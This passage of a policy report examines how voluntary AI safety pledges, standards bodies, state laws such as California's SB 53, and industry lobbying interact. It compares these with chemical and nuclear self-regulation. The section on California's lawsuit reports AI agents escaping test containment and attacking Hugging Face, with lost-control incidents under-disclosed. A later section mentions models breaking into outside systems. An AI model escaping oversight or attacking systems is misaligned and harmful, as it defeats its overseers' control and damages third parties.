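These provisions never took effect. Colorado's legislature first postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April, xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law focuses on requirements to tell people about automated decisions and give them ways to challenge the results. It no longer requires a risk management program, so the standards no longer have a special role under the law.

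Texas has had a similar defense in force since January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework.

Such defenses reward companies for following a standard but do not require them to. They also make the standard's content much more important. If NIST or SC 42 weakens a requirement, a company may be able to qualify for a defense with less effort, without any change to the law. Legislatures can limit this by naming a particular edition, but they then have to update the law whenever the standard improves.

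### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California took a different approach in Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

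The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The developer therefore has to explain what it does with standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 but does not have to adopt any particular one.

Senate Bill 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework or make a materially false statement about following it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

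The law makes the voluntary promises in a developer's published framework binding, whereas under the Seoul commitments a developer could quietly ignore them. The developer can still change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain its reasons. It could therefore drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, provided that it disclosed the change.

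New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. After amendments in 2026, it will take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Broken promises as deception

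Consumer protection law can apply to promises that no AI statute mentions. The Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the agency does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

The Federal Trade Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order against the company and seeks penalties if the company violates it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. A developer that broke a safety pledge would probably face an order first, and a large penalty only if it violated that order.

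States can act faster. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI actually missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

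The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

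The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not Senate Bill 53. The state therefore does not have to rely on a law written for AI, although the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that violate other statutes.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. A thousand violations would cost each of the two OpenAI entities $2.5 million, a small sum for OpenAI. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a binding order to end the practices. The order could matter more than the fines. If it required isolated test environments and constant monitoring, safeguards that OpenAI had described voluntarily, the company would be legally bound to maintain them and could be held in contempt of court for neglecting them.

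Courts often dismiss vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" as ordinary promotion, which gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague claims to specific ones. Statutes that specify what a company must disclose, such as Senate Bill 53, partly counter this incentive.

### Voluntary practice as evidence of reasonable care

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts commonly let both sides use industry standards as evidence of what was reasonable. If an AI agent escaped during testing and damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could point out that the developer had ignored a published standard on isolating tests. If the developer had followed the standard, it could use that in its defense.

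In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

That reasoning is relevant to OpenAI's defense that other labs face the same problem. A judge deciding whether OpenAI unreasonably endangered the public may well consider what other developers did, even though California's suit is not a negligence case. If all of them had trouble containing their models, that might show the problem was hard to prevent, or equally that they all should have taken more precautions before running such tests.

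Courts also often admit a company's own policies as evidence against it. They usually do not treat breaking an internal rule as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves higher standards than the law requires. A developer that promises more than its rivals still takes on some legal risk, because an opponent can cite the promise in a lawsuit.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

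Congress can override state AI laws, but so far it has not passed a general law to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then failed to get similar language into the annual defense bill.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In it, he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he also asked his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026.

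Those recommendations would leave states free to enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, so a suit like California's could probably go ahead even if Congress overrode Senate Bill 53. Developers have an interest in whether Congress does this, and the industry has spent some of its political money on the issue.

The Accord could become part of a federal law. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to codify the steps it describes. That would presumably mean requiring a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The text does not set a date or specify who would have to comply.

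### Does voluntary practice lead to good law?

Senate Bill 53 supports the view that voluntary practice helps lawmakers write good laws. Several developers had been publishing safety frameworks for a year or more when California's legislature took up the bill. Lawmakers could see that such frameworks were feasible, what they usually contained, and where companies left gaps. If they had written detailed testing rules in 2023, they would probably have chosen tests that soon became obsolete as models improved. Standards committees can also help lawmakers by settling definitions and training people to check compliance.

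Critics reply that voluntary commitments give officials a reason to delay regulation. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments intended them to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and more than three years later Congress has still not passed it. Relying on formal standards can also cause delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

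A law based on existing practice may also have the same weaknesses as that practice. Senate Bill 53 sets no maximum level of risk because the frameworks it builds on leave that decision to each company. The law can even encourage weaker promises, since a developer that commits to less has fewer ways to violate it. Developers weakened their commitments to pause in this period, but they mostly cited competition, so the law may have had little effect on those decisions.

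California's Senate Bill 53 went beyond what companies already did by requiring incident reports to the state, protecting employees who report dangers, and adding penalties. A federal law that only copied the Accord would add penalties for failing to hire an auditor, but it would not require companies to publish the audit or hold back a dangerous model. If Congress also overrode state AI laws, developers could have fewer duties to the public than they now have in California.

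## Why companies sign pledges and join consortia

A company that makes a safety promise takes on costs and legal risks that a competitor making no promise avoids. Most research on why companies make such promises concerns pollution, where voluntary programs have existed for decades. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives from that research: deterring lobbying for tighter standards, encouraging standards that hurt rivals more than the company itself, avoiding lawsuits and boycotts, and attracting fewer inspections.

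For AI companies there are six main explanations, which differ in what they predict.

| Motive | Who should join, and when |
|---|---|
| Forestalling a law | Companies that a law would cost the most, when one looks likely |
| Protecting a shared reputation | Companies that the public associates with the industry, after an accident or scandal |
| Learning early about future rules | Companies of all kinds, in bodies that write guidance |
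| Raising rivals' costs | Companies that already meet the terms, if rivals will have to meet them too |
| Winning government business or favor | Government suppliers and companies that need official decisions, whenever officials ask |
| Concern about the risks | Companies willing to accept costly terms even if rivals do not |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and its executives have little reason to admit to the less flattering ones. Which companies join, and when, is therefore better evidence of their motives than what their executives say.

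### A simple model of forestalling

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled how companies can forestall a law by voluntarily cutting pollution. Consumers who want a law have to spend time and money organizing for it. If companies cut pollution far enough, the extra benefit of a law is no longer worth that effort. Consistent with the theory, firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, as measured by membership in conservation groups.

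A much simpler version needs only the cost of the pledge (C), the cost that a law would impose on the company (L), and the probability of the law without the pledge (p₀) and with it (p₁). The company gains by signing if:

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose a law would cost a developer $400 million and a pledge would lower the law's probability from 30% to 20%. The pledge would save the developer an expected $40 million, which is 10% of $400 million. The developer signs if the promised tests and audits cost $25 million, for an expected gain of $15 million, but refuses if they cost $60 million.

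Vague terms attract companies because they make a pledge easier to keep. But a pledge that does not change what companies do should also do little to reduce demand for a law, unless the public cannot tell that the pledge is empty.

A pledge can also benefit a company without making a law less likely, by leading to a milder law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the Accord binding. In the example, if the probability of a law stayed at 30% but the pledge became the model for a milder law costing $250 million, the company's expected cost from the law would fall from $120 million to $75 million. That $45 million saving would exceed the pledge's $25 million cost.

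Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger, which is a reason to doubt that pledges prevent laws. Congress's failure to regulate advanced AI is consistent with either explanation. The 2023 commitments may have persuaded lawmakers to wait, or the White House may have sought them because it expected little from Congress. Ee and O'Brien wrote at the time that the commitments could become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

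### Free riding

A law would apply to every developer, including those that refused to sign, so each company can benefit from its competitors' promises. Suppose that five developers each face the $400 million law, and that each signature costs $25 million and lowers the law's probability by two percentage points. One company's results depend on what the others do:

| What happens | Fall in probability | Benefit to the company | Cost to the company | Net result |
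|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sign | 10 points | $40 million | $25 million | +$15 million |
| The other four sign | 8 points | $32 million | $0 | +$32 million |
| Only this company signs | 2 points | $8 million | $25 million | −$17 million |
| Nobody signs | 0 points | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each company does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Yet all five would be better off if they all signed.

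A company with much more at stake might sign anyway. If the law would cost one developer $2 billion, its signature would be worth $40 million to it. Such a company might also organize the others. Stan reports that Mark Zuckerberg pitched the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping.

The government can also strengthen the incentive to sign by treating the pledge as a failure unless every major company signs. The five companies then get the full 10-point reduction only if all of them sign, so signing is worth $40 million to each. The White House did not set this condition for the Accord, which went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon.

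The easiest solution to free riding is a cheap pledge. If keeping the pledge cost each company only $5 million and still lowered the probability by two points, every company would sign, because its own benefit would be $8 million. Free riding therefore favors pledges with terms that no company has much reason to refuse.

### When membership is a reliable signal

Companies have less reason to free ride if members get something that outsiders cannot. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes voluntary programs as clubs whose members pay to meet standards that benefit the public and, in return, share the club's good reputation. But if every company joins, membership no longer distinguishes one company from another.

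Membership is a sign that a company is careful only if careless companies have reason not to join. Suppose customers' trust in members is worth $30 million to a developer, and joining costs a careful developer $10 million because it already runs most of the required tests. A careless developer would have to spend $50 million to catch up, so it stays out, and customers can rely on membership as a sign of care.

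Prakash and Potoski point out in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that joining a club and keeping its rules are separate decisions. If the careless developer can join for $5 million and ignore the rules, it gains $25 million and customers learn nothing from its membership. To keep it out, the expected penalty must exceed $25 million. If auditors catch only half of violators, the penalty itself must exceed $50 million.

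Potoski and Prakash tested their theory on ISO 14001, an environmental standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, sets requirements for an organization's management system. They studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and estimated that certified facilities complied better with government regulations than they would have without certification. The estimate accounted for past compliance and for the chance that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits deterred deliberate violations and that the management system caught accidental ones, but they had no direct evidence of this.

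Stricter voluntary programs have more difficulty attracting members. Tremblay Boire, Gugerty and Prakash (2016), in *Regulation by Reputation*, note that monitoring and sanctions make membership more expensive. But *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a review of more than 400 programs, found that weak monitoring and enforcement let members shirk. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe the same tension in programs run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The government programs that offered the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this partly to how agencies designed the programs.

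Similarly, among AI consortia, the Frontier Model Forum has demanding entry criteria and had six members in June 2026, while NIST's consortium is free to join and has 187.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so few companies could repair their reputations alone. In a chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Nash observes that such codes appear in industries that the public thinks lack self-control.

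The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care program in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. In principle, using less office paper could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

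*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program became cleaner. It tracked 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that companies reported to the government. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

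Large, well-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than their peers. After the program began, nonmembers' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar facilities.

The evidence that joining made firms worse is weak, as King and Lenox acknowledge. The gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between firms, a test that relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or the program may have drawn attention to outsiders and pushed them to improve. King and Lenox were more confident that the program had not made its members improve faster.

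They argue that poor performers used membership as a "smoke screen", gaining the program's good reputation without doing the work. Companies could use AI pledges the same way. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

The chemical industry later tightened its Responsible Care program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the industry had replaced the program's old codes with a management system and added mandatory security requirements with third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program.

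### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry. The title echoes a utility chief executive who told his peers that each license holder was a hostage of every other, because one more accident could close all their plants.

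The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks there and several more on preparation and review. About a third of the inspectors were permanent, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but not from the utility being inspected.

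The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 and revealed the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that one executive called the process "management by embarrassment".

Nuclear utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with better grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. INPO reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a plant down.

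Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits nuclear safety more to executives' involvement and tough private reviews than to federal authority. But the best-known case suggests that peer pressure was not enough by itself. From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, but top managers kept their jobs until 1988, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant and a panel convened by INPO had condemned the company's recovery plan.

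American nuclear reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Taylor and Wolak think INPO was a major cause of the improvement, but they also point to mergers, state rules that rewarded utilities for running their plants more, and competitive electricity markets. Because the whole industry took part in INPO, nobody can compare its members with similar American utilities that stayed out, as King and Lenox could with chemical firms.

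INPO's experience also offers a reasonable case for keeping some of the Accord's audit findings private. INPO first sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees found their language timid because chief executives feared the consequences of frank criticism. It then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said that discussions became more candid. At INPO, however, the insurer could see the grades and the regulator heard about serious problems, while the Accord does not require companies to tell anyone outside what the audits find.

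### Which conditions hold in AI

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990–96 | INPO | Advanced AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | 130 to 160 firms | 26 utilities | Six signers of the Accord |
| Who checks members | The companies themselves | Teams from INPO and other utilities | Auditors that each company hires |
| Government backing | None for the codes | A regulator that can shut plants | No licensing, though Commerce has used export controls |
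| Insurance backing | None in the program | Lower premiums for better grades | None in the Accord |
| Competition | Ordinary | Limited by price regulation | Intense |

Developers of advanced AI are a small group, like the nuclear utilities, which should make free riding easier to notice. It is less clear that an accident at one developer would threaten the others. Taylor and Wolak argue that countries could close every reactor after an accident because they can generate electricity in other ways, whereas governments consider banks too important to abandon. AI now looks more like finance. Several developers' models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, but the government did not shut down the industry. The export controls in June applied only to Anthropic, and customers who lost access to its models could buy from a competitor.

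One company's trouble can still affect others, as when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 soon afterward. But developers have much less reason than nuclear utilities to spend money on policing one another, and some may gain from a rival's failure.

Peer inspection would also be harder. The National Commission warned that oil companies might not want competitors to see proprietary technology and would need assurances about antitrust law. An engineer from one AI developer who inspected another could learn how it trains its models, and that knowledge could be worth billions of dollars. AI developers therefore need to be inspected by people who do not work for a competitor.

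King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to spot a violation. No single body in AI combines that independence and knowledge with the power to impose sanctions. The Commerce Department's testing center has the expertise and sees models before release, but it cannot punish a developer. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but has no routine access to unreleased models. Outside auditors may become well informed under the Accord, but their only sanction is an unfavorable report to directors.

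### Testing the motives against companies' choices

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although they had joined other White House efforts. This suggests that companies don't sign mainly to win the government's favor. Both signed a 2025 pledge to support AI education, according to THE Journal's *More than 60 Organizations Sign White House Pledge to Support AI Education* (2025). The White House also listed Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies participating or interested in the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science and energy, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Google Among 24 Firms Joining US AI 'Genesis Mission'* (2025).

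These programs offered good publicity or possible business, while the Accord requires an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies may sign on to programs that require little or bring in profit just to gain favor, but that may not be enough to get them to join more demanding ones. Microsoft and Amazon may also be free riding, because if the six signers prevented a law, both companies would avoid it without signing.

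Google and Meta made the same choices as the US government on the Accord and the Paris Call, which is consistent with wanting to please the government. But Microsoft did the opposite, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so this motive cannot explain every company's choices.

The timing of the pledges fits both a wish to forestall regulation and a wish to protect the industry's shared reputation. The first pledges came while the White House was pursuing legislation, and the Accord followed a summer of alarming incidents. Nvidia's signature fits the first motive slightly better. The public is unlikely to blame a chipmaker when someone else's model hacks a company, but a law that slowed the training of models could cost Nvidia a lot of sales. However, Nvidia also needs the government's permission for some chip exports, which gives it another reason to seek favor by signing.

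When Adobe and Salesforce signed the 2023 commitments, they had less to fear from a law on frontier models than OpenAI and Google did. The pledge also required little of them, and signing it associated them with those two companies. Club theory can explain why they joined, but it also implies that customers could learn very little from their signatures.

Early knowledge of rules better explains why companies join NIST's consortium than why they sign pledges. Consortium members get a preview of NIST's guidance, and the text of the Accord includes no comparable benefit. Banks and hospitals that never signed the White House commitments joined the consortium.

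The desire to raise rivals' costs is a weak explanation for a pledge by itself, because a pledge binds only the companies that sign it. Amazon and Microsoft currently have fewer obligations under the Accord than their competitors. A signer could hope to raise its rivals' costs only if it expected customers or lawmakers to require the same terms of every company.

If companies are concerned about the risks, they should accept burdensome terms before their rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing in August 2024, almost two years before Google, Microsoft and xAI. That is some evidence of concern, though the two companies also benefited from early access to government experts. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause, which is evidence against concern outweighing competition. The withdrawal is still consistent with a company being willing to accept the burdens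 of safety only if its rivals do too.

A company's decision to sign a pledge or join a consortium usually fits at least two motives, so the decision alone doesn't show why the company made it. Internal emails and board papers from the weeks before a signing would be much better evidence, and lawsuits such as California's case against OpenAI may eventually make some of them public.

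## How companies influence the content of safety standards

A company that signs a pledge or joins a consortium can often help shape its terms. The worst result is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public come to serve the industry. In a classic 1971 argument, the economist George Stigler claimed that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their benefit. He focused mainly on established companies that use government to keep out competitors, for example through licenses that newcomers struggle to get.

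Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), also covered industries that weaken the rules they face. They thought people alleged capture too easily, so they asked for evidence of three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough for others to dispute
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift

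Capture also comes in degrees. A weakly captured rule still does the public some good, though less than it should, while a strongly captured one leaves the public worse off than having no rule.

The test separates capture from ordinary expert advice. Suppose NIST recommends 200 hours of testing in draft guidance, and a developer shows that a 20-hour method finds the same flaws. If NIST adopts the shorter method, the developer saves money and the public loses nothing. The same change could be capture if the developer had withheld results showing that the shorter method missed a dangerous capability.

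*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists features of AI that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the companies. Policymakers who realize they lack knowledge ask for help from people who have a stake in the answer.

### What policy experts have observed

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most direct study of the subject. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and experts at think tanks and other nonprofits. Each interviewee saw a list of ways to influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered most in AI.

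| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power shape research |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only favorable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to well-known executives and engineers |
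| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor content and build ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies fund campaigns or offer officials prestige |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Companies send more material than officials can assess |

Voluntary commitments were an example of agenda-setting. One interviewee thought the 2023 White House commitments and Anthropic's safety policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California's Senate Bill 53, which holds developers to their own safety frameworks, partly fits that view.

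Most interviewees worried that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described. One of them thought developers had little reason to create barriers for competitors because they had not yet successfully commercialized their products. This reason is much weaker now that developers have commercially successful products.

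Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to providing legal certainty, so they would often have disagreed about whether a given policy had moved away from the public interest.

The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The list may have prompted some answers, the sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also predate Trump's second term, when executives' personal access to the president became much more important.

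*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is newer and broader but less useful for judging any one case. It defines 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common argument for looser rules was that regulation stifles innovation. The categories include companies breaking existing laws or interpreting them creatively, which is different from writing weak ones. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and the count partly reflects what journalists choose to cover.

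### Public comments

A federal agency proposing a binding rule must normally publish the draft, invite comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information to find out whether companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

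In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, so companies may be making some of their more formal arguments through trade associations.

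Companies, civil society groups and universities all cited their own work. Of the 38 organizations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Citations are an imperfect measure of influence. A developer can describe an unpublished test result without citing anything, and an agency may find that result more useful than a long list of references. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They conclude only that comments alone do not seem to give companies control over the information regulators receive.

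Neither Order 14409 nor the Accord went through this process. People changed those texts in meetings and phone calls, which leave researchers far less to count.

### Lobbying and staff movement

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Meta's total includes lobbying on issues such as privacy and children's safety, so it overstates the company's spending on AI lobbying.

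These reports reveal little about executives' direct contact with senior officials, the most powerful form of access. They list the topics a company lobbied on and the parts of government it contacted, but not individual conversations. A chief executive who occasionally calls the president does not normally have to register as a lobbyist, because federal law counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work time for a client or employer.

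People also move between companies and government. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office was previously an executive at Scale AI. Elizabeth Kelly stepped down as director of the US AI Safety Institute in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, became a managing director at BGR, a lobbying firm that analyzes AI policy for clients.

None of these moves proves that anyone favored a company. The government needs people who understand AI, and many of them have worked for developers. The danger is that officials will avoid offending a future employer, or will share a former employer's assumptions without noticing. One interviewee expected more of these moves once binding rules exist, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

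### Money for research and elections

By funding research, companies can affect safety standards several years before anyone drafts them. University laboratories often can't afford the computing power needed to study large models, so they depend on developers for access or funding. A company can support researchers who already agree with it, and their work will then reach officials more often, even if the support changes nobody's mind.

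The independence of evaluators therefore also matters. Interviewees warned that auditors might have poor incentives or absorb the industry's outlook by attending the same events. Birhane and colleagues point out that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on AI's harms, including the one where their own paper appeared. Sponsorship did not keep that paper out, but it may influence less confrontational researchers less visibly.

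Companies and their executives also spend money on elections. Elon Musk gave about $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. In the 2026 midterms, groups backed by people in the AI industry competed with each other:

| Group | Main backers from the industry | Early funding | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | More than $100 million in commitments when it launched in August 2025 | Light national rules in place of state laws |
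| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Stronger safeguards, including state laws |

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Such a campaign can discourage legislators in other states from writing similar laws if they expect to face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Anthropic's gift can reassure them that they would have support. The commitments to Leading the Future were at least five times as large as that gift, but neither sum is a total for the election, and spending more does not guarantee votes.

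### The order that Trump pulled

After Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, officials spent weeks negotiating the text of what became Order 14409. The draft invited companies to give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agencies had briefed the leading developers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, also attended briefings and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan.

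He then changed his position. On May 21, with executives already traveling to the signing ceremony, Sacks called Trump to object. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Semafor reported that their argument also appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff. Trump postponed the signing and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

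Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. The Washington Times (2026) reported that people in the industry also worried that a long testing window could delay products and stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety tests. Sharing models with these countries benefits the public as well as the companies, because British testers, for example, might find problems that American testers miss.

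The delay lasted 12 days. Senior aides persuaded Trump that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, and he signed a revised version privately on June 2. The government's access had fallen from a maximum of 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

The only other notable difference BGR found is that the May draft told the agencies to consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the commerce secretary through that director. Commerce had been competing with the intelligence agencies for control of testing, which probably explains the change better than company influence does.

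People close to the industry disagreed about who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter window "the AI industry’s latest victory". Cooksey called it a minor win but thought Sacks had "lost the war", because the government still decides which models count as covered and could still make the system mandatory later. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft similarly expects that the secret benchmark may inform later rules.

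The evidence of industry action is strong for the postponement. The calls came just before it, several news organizations reported them, and the participants wanted to stop the signing. The evidence is weaker for the change from 90 days to 30, because no published account shows who proposed 30 days, and aides may have picked it as a compromise.

The policy shifted toward what the industry wanted, but not very far, because both versions were voluntary and set only a maximum window. The longer window would have mattered if agencies had used it as the starting point for negotiations with each company.

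The hardest claim to support is that the shift harmed the public. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 79% of Republican voters favored government testing before release. Voters who want testing presumably want enough time for it, but the poll cannot show whether 30 days is enough. A longer review could find more dangers, though it would also delay tools that banks and hospitals could use against hackers. The government has not published evidence on how much testers find in their second and third months.

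Current evidence suggests that companies used private access to delay the order and probably to weaken it slightly. That would be weak capture if the lost 60 days turn out to matter for safety. The government could help settle that question by reporting how often its testers were still finding serious problems when their 30 days ended.

### The Accord and the plan before it

The Accord came six weeks after a dispute over a much stronger proposal. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it through fees, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees it and reviews changes to its rules.

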